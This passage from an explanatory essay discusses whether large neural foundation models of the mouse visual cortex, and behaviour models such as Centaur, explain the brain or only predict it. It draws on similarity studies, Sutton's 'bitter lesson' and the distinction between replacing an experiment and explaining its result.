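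Hodgkin and Huxley also fitted some of their variables to data, so the contrast with them is a little overstated. But they then predicted impulses from a different kind of measurement, which is a bigger step than going from natural videos to moving dots. Vafa's experiment also shows that we can tell the difference without relying on a feeling of understanding, because the transformer failed when researchers tested it on a different kind of question about the same planets. No experiment has yet compared Wang and colleagues' predictions with what happens when someone changes the cortex itself.

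### What the mouse model represents inside

In January 2026, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues showed the mouse model 88 sequences of drifting stripes and moving dots (*How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*). They compared the units at each stage of the model with neurons that others had recorded in the retina and V1 of mice.

The early filter layers look least like an animal's visual system. Activity in the first layer barely distinguishes one kind of stimulus from another, whereas activity in the retina does so clearly. Some units stay highly active whatever the stimulus, unlike any cells in the retina. The recurrent stage is much more like V1. Its similarity to V1 averaged 0.53 over four standard measures, compared with 0.21 to 0.32 for the filter layers.

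After that the resemblance declines. In the readout stage, just before the final weighted sums, the units form separate clusters whose members respond almost identically, whereas V1 neurons vary smoothly from one kind of response to another. The final sums restore this smooth variation, but too many of the predicted neurons respond only briefly. Bertram and colleagues conclude that the model gets its accuracy from a large number of specialised features, not from a biologically plausible mechanism, and call it only a "partial digital twin". They recommend adding recurrent connections to the early layers and using fewer features in the readout.

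Other researchers have found weaknesses in the similarity measures that the study averaged. One measure gave the first filter layer a high score for what looks like an unrelated reason, which is that repeating stripes make the layer's activity go round in loops. The study covers one model and a narrow set of moving patterns, and Wang and colleagues never claimed that their filter layers correspond to the retina. The results therefore count mainly against using the model's stages as a guide to the stages of the mouse's visual system. They don't undermine the barcodes, because a barcode summarises how a neuron responds and can be related to the neuron's shape whether or not the brain contains the features it refers to.

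### The case for accepting complexity

Zador, like Serre and Pavlick, assumes that there is something simpler to find, but The Transmitter's *Accepting “the bitter lesson” and embracing the brain’s complexity* (2025) argues that the search for simple accounts is part of the problem. Neural activity depends on context, on a lifetime of learning and on many neurons at once, so a simple analysis of one controlled experiment is unlikely to hold outside that experiment. The essay recommends that neuroscientists pool their recordings and train very large models on them, as engineers have done with text.

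The argument's title comes from Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay about how to build AI. Sutton observed that general methods which improve with more computation have repeatedly beaten systems with researchers' own ideas built in. He concluded that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that people should stop looking for simple ways to think about them.

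Sutton's evidence concerns which methods produce capable systems. Large models can predict best even where a short account exists, as Newton's law does for the planets in Vafa's study, so their success does not show that the brain has no short account. Some parts of the brain seem fairly simple. In *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025) modelled V1 neurons in mice and monkeys with networks of only two layers, and the averaged formula predicted people's choices between products as well as Centaur did. But short accounts of these small parts are not a short account of the whole brain.

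Compact descriptions of the brain may also be hard to find in practice. According to The Transmitter's *Trading places*, finding all the circuits in a network can, in the worst case, require a number of experiments that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Twenty neurons have about a million subsets that researchers could silence, and forty have about a trillion. Real brains may be easier to study than the worst case, but researchers cannot count on finding a compact description even where one exists. If they fail, a large model that predicts well is much better than nothing, especially for medicine. For example, accurate predictions matter more than a theory for a device that stimulates the brain to prevent seizures.

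Even supporters of scale still seem to want explanations, since the 2025 essay says that large models will help to "uncover the principles that underlie brain function". To find those principles, researchers would still have to interpret the models in the way that Serre and Pavlick ask for.

### When a model can replace an experiment

Much of this dispute comes from confusing two uses of a model. A model that replaces an experiment has to give the result the experiment would have given, while a model that explains the result has to show what the result depends on. Da Pelo and colleagues recall a remark by Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener that the best model of a cat is another cat, or preferably the same one. An exact copy of a cat could replace the original in any experiment, but having it would not help us understand cats, because we would still have to experiment on the copy as we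 do on the original.

Models like Wang and colleagues' are useful in the same way, but researchers have to establish their limits by testing them against the animal. Preferred orientations in the model matched those in the animal to within a few degrees for thousands of neurons, so it is reasonable to use the model to predict the preferred orientations of similar, untested neurons. Researchers would have to check again for neurons with weak preferences or for stimuli unlike any in the comparison.

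The limits are tighter for Centaur. A psychologist could reasonably use it to choose between two versions of a gambling game like those in its training data. If she used it to plan a memory study with lists of 20 digits, it might wrongly predict that everyone would remember all of them. Researchers most want a substitute for experiments nobody has tried, but they have the least reason to trust Centaur on those. Its predictions can help them decide which experiment to run, but they still need to test surprising predictions on people.

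An explanation has to hold up when someone interferes with the causes, and a prediction like the barometer's does not. *Trading places* gives the example of L-DOPA, a Parkinson's drug that also causes headaches. The headaches could help predict who will improve, but treating them would not stop the improvement. Centaur may similarly predict people's choices from habits that are not the reason for those choices. Psychologists could test this by changing the supposed reason, such as the reliability of the experts, and checking whether people's choices and the model's predictions change together.

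Wang and colleagues' model could explain the mouse visual cortex even though it is large and was trained on recordings. The fly network is also large, and its units stand for identified cells whose connections affect its predictions. Researchers could combine the two approaches by using the MICrONS map to connect the model's neurons and then fitting the strengths of the connections to the recordings. The corresponding test for the mouse would be to silence one type of cell in a living animal and check whether the model correctly predicts what happens to the other neurons.
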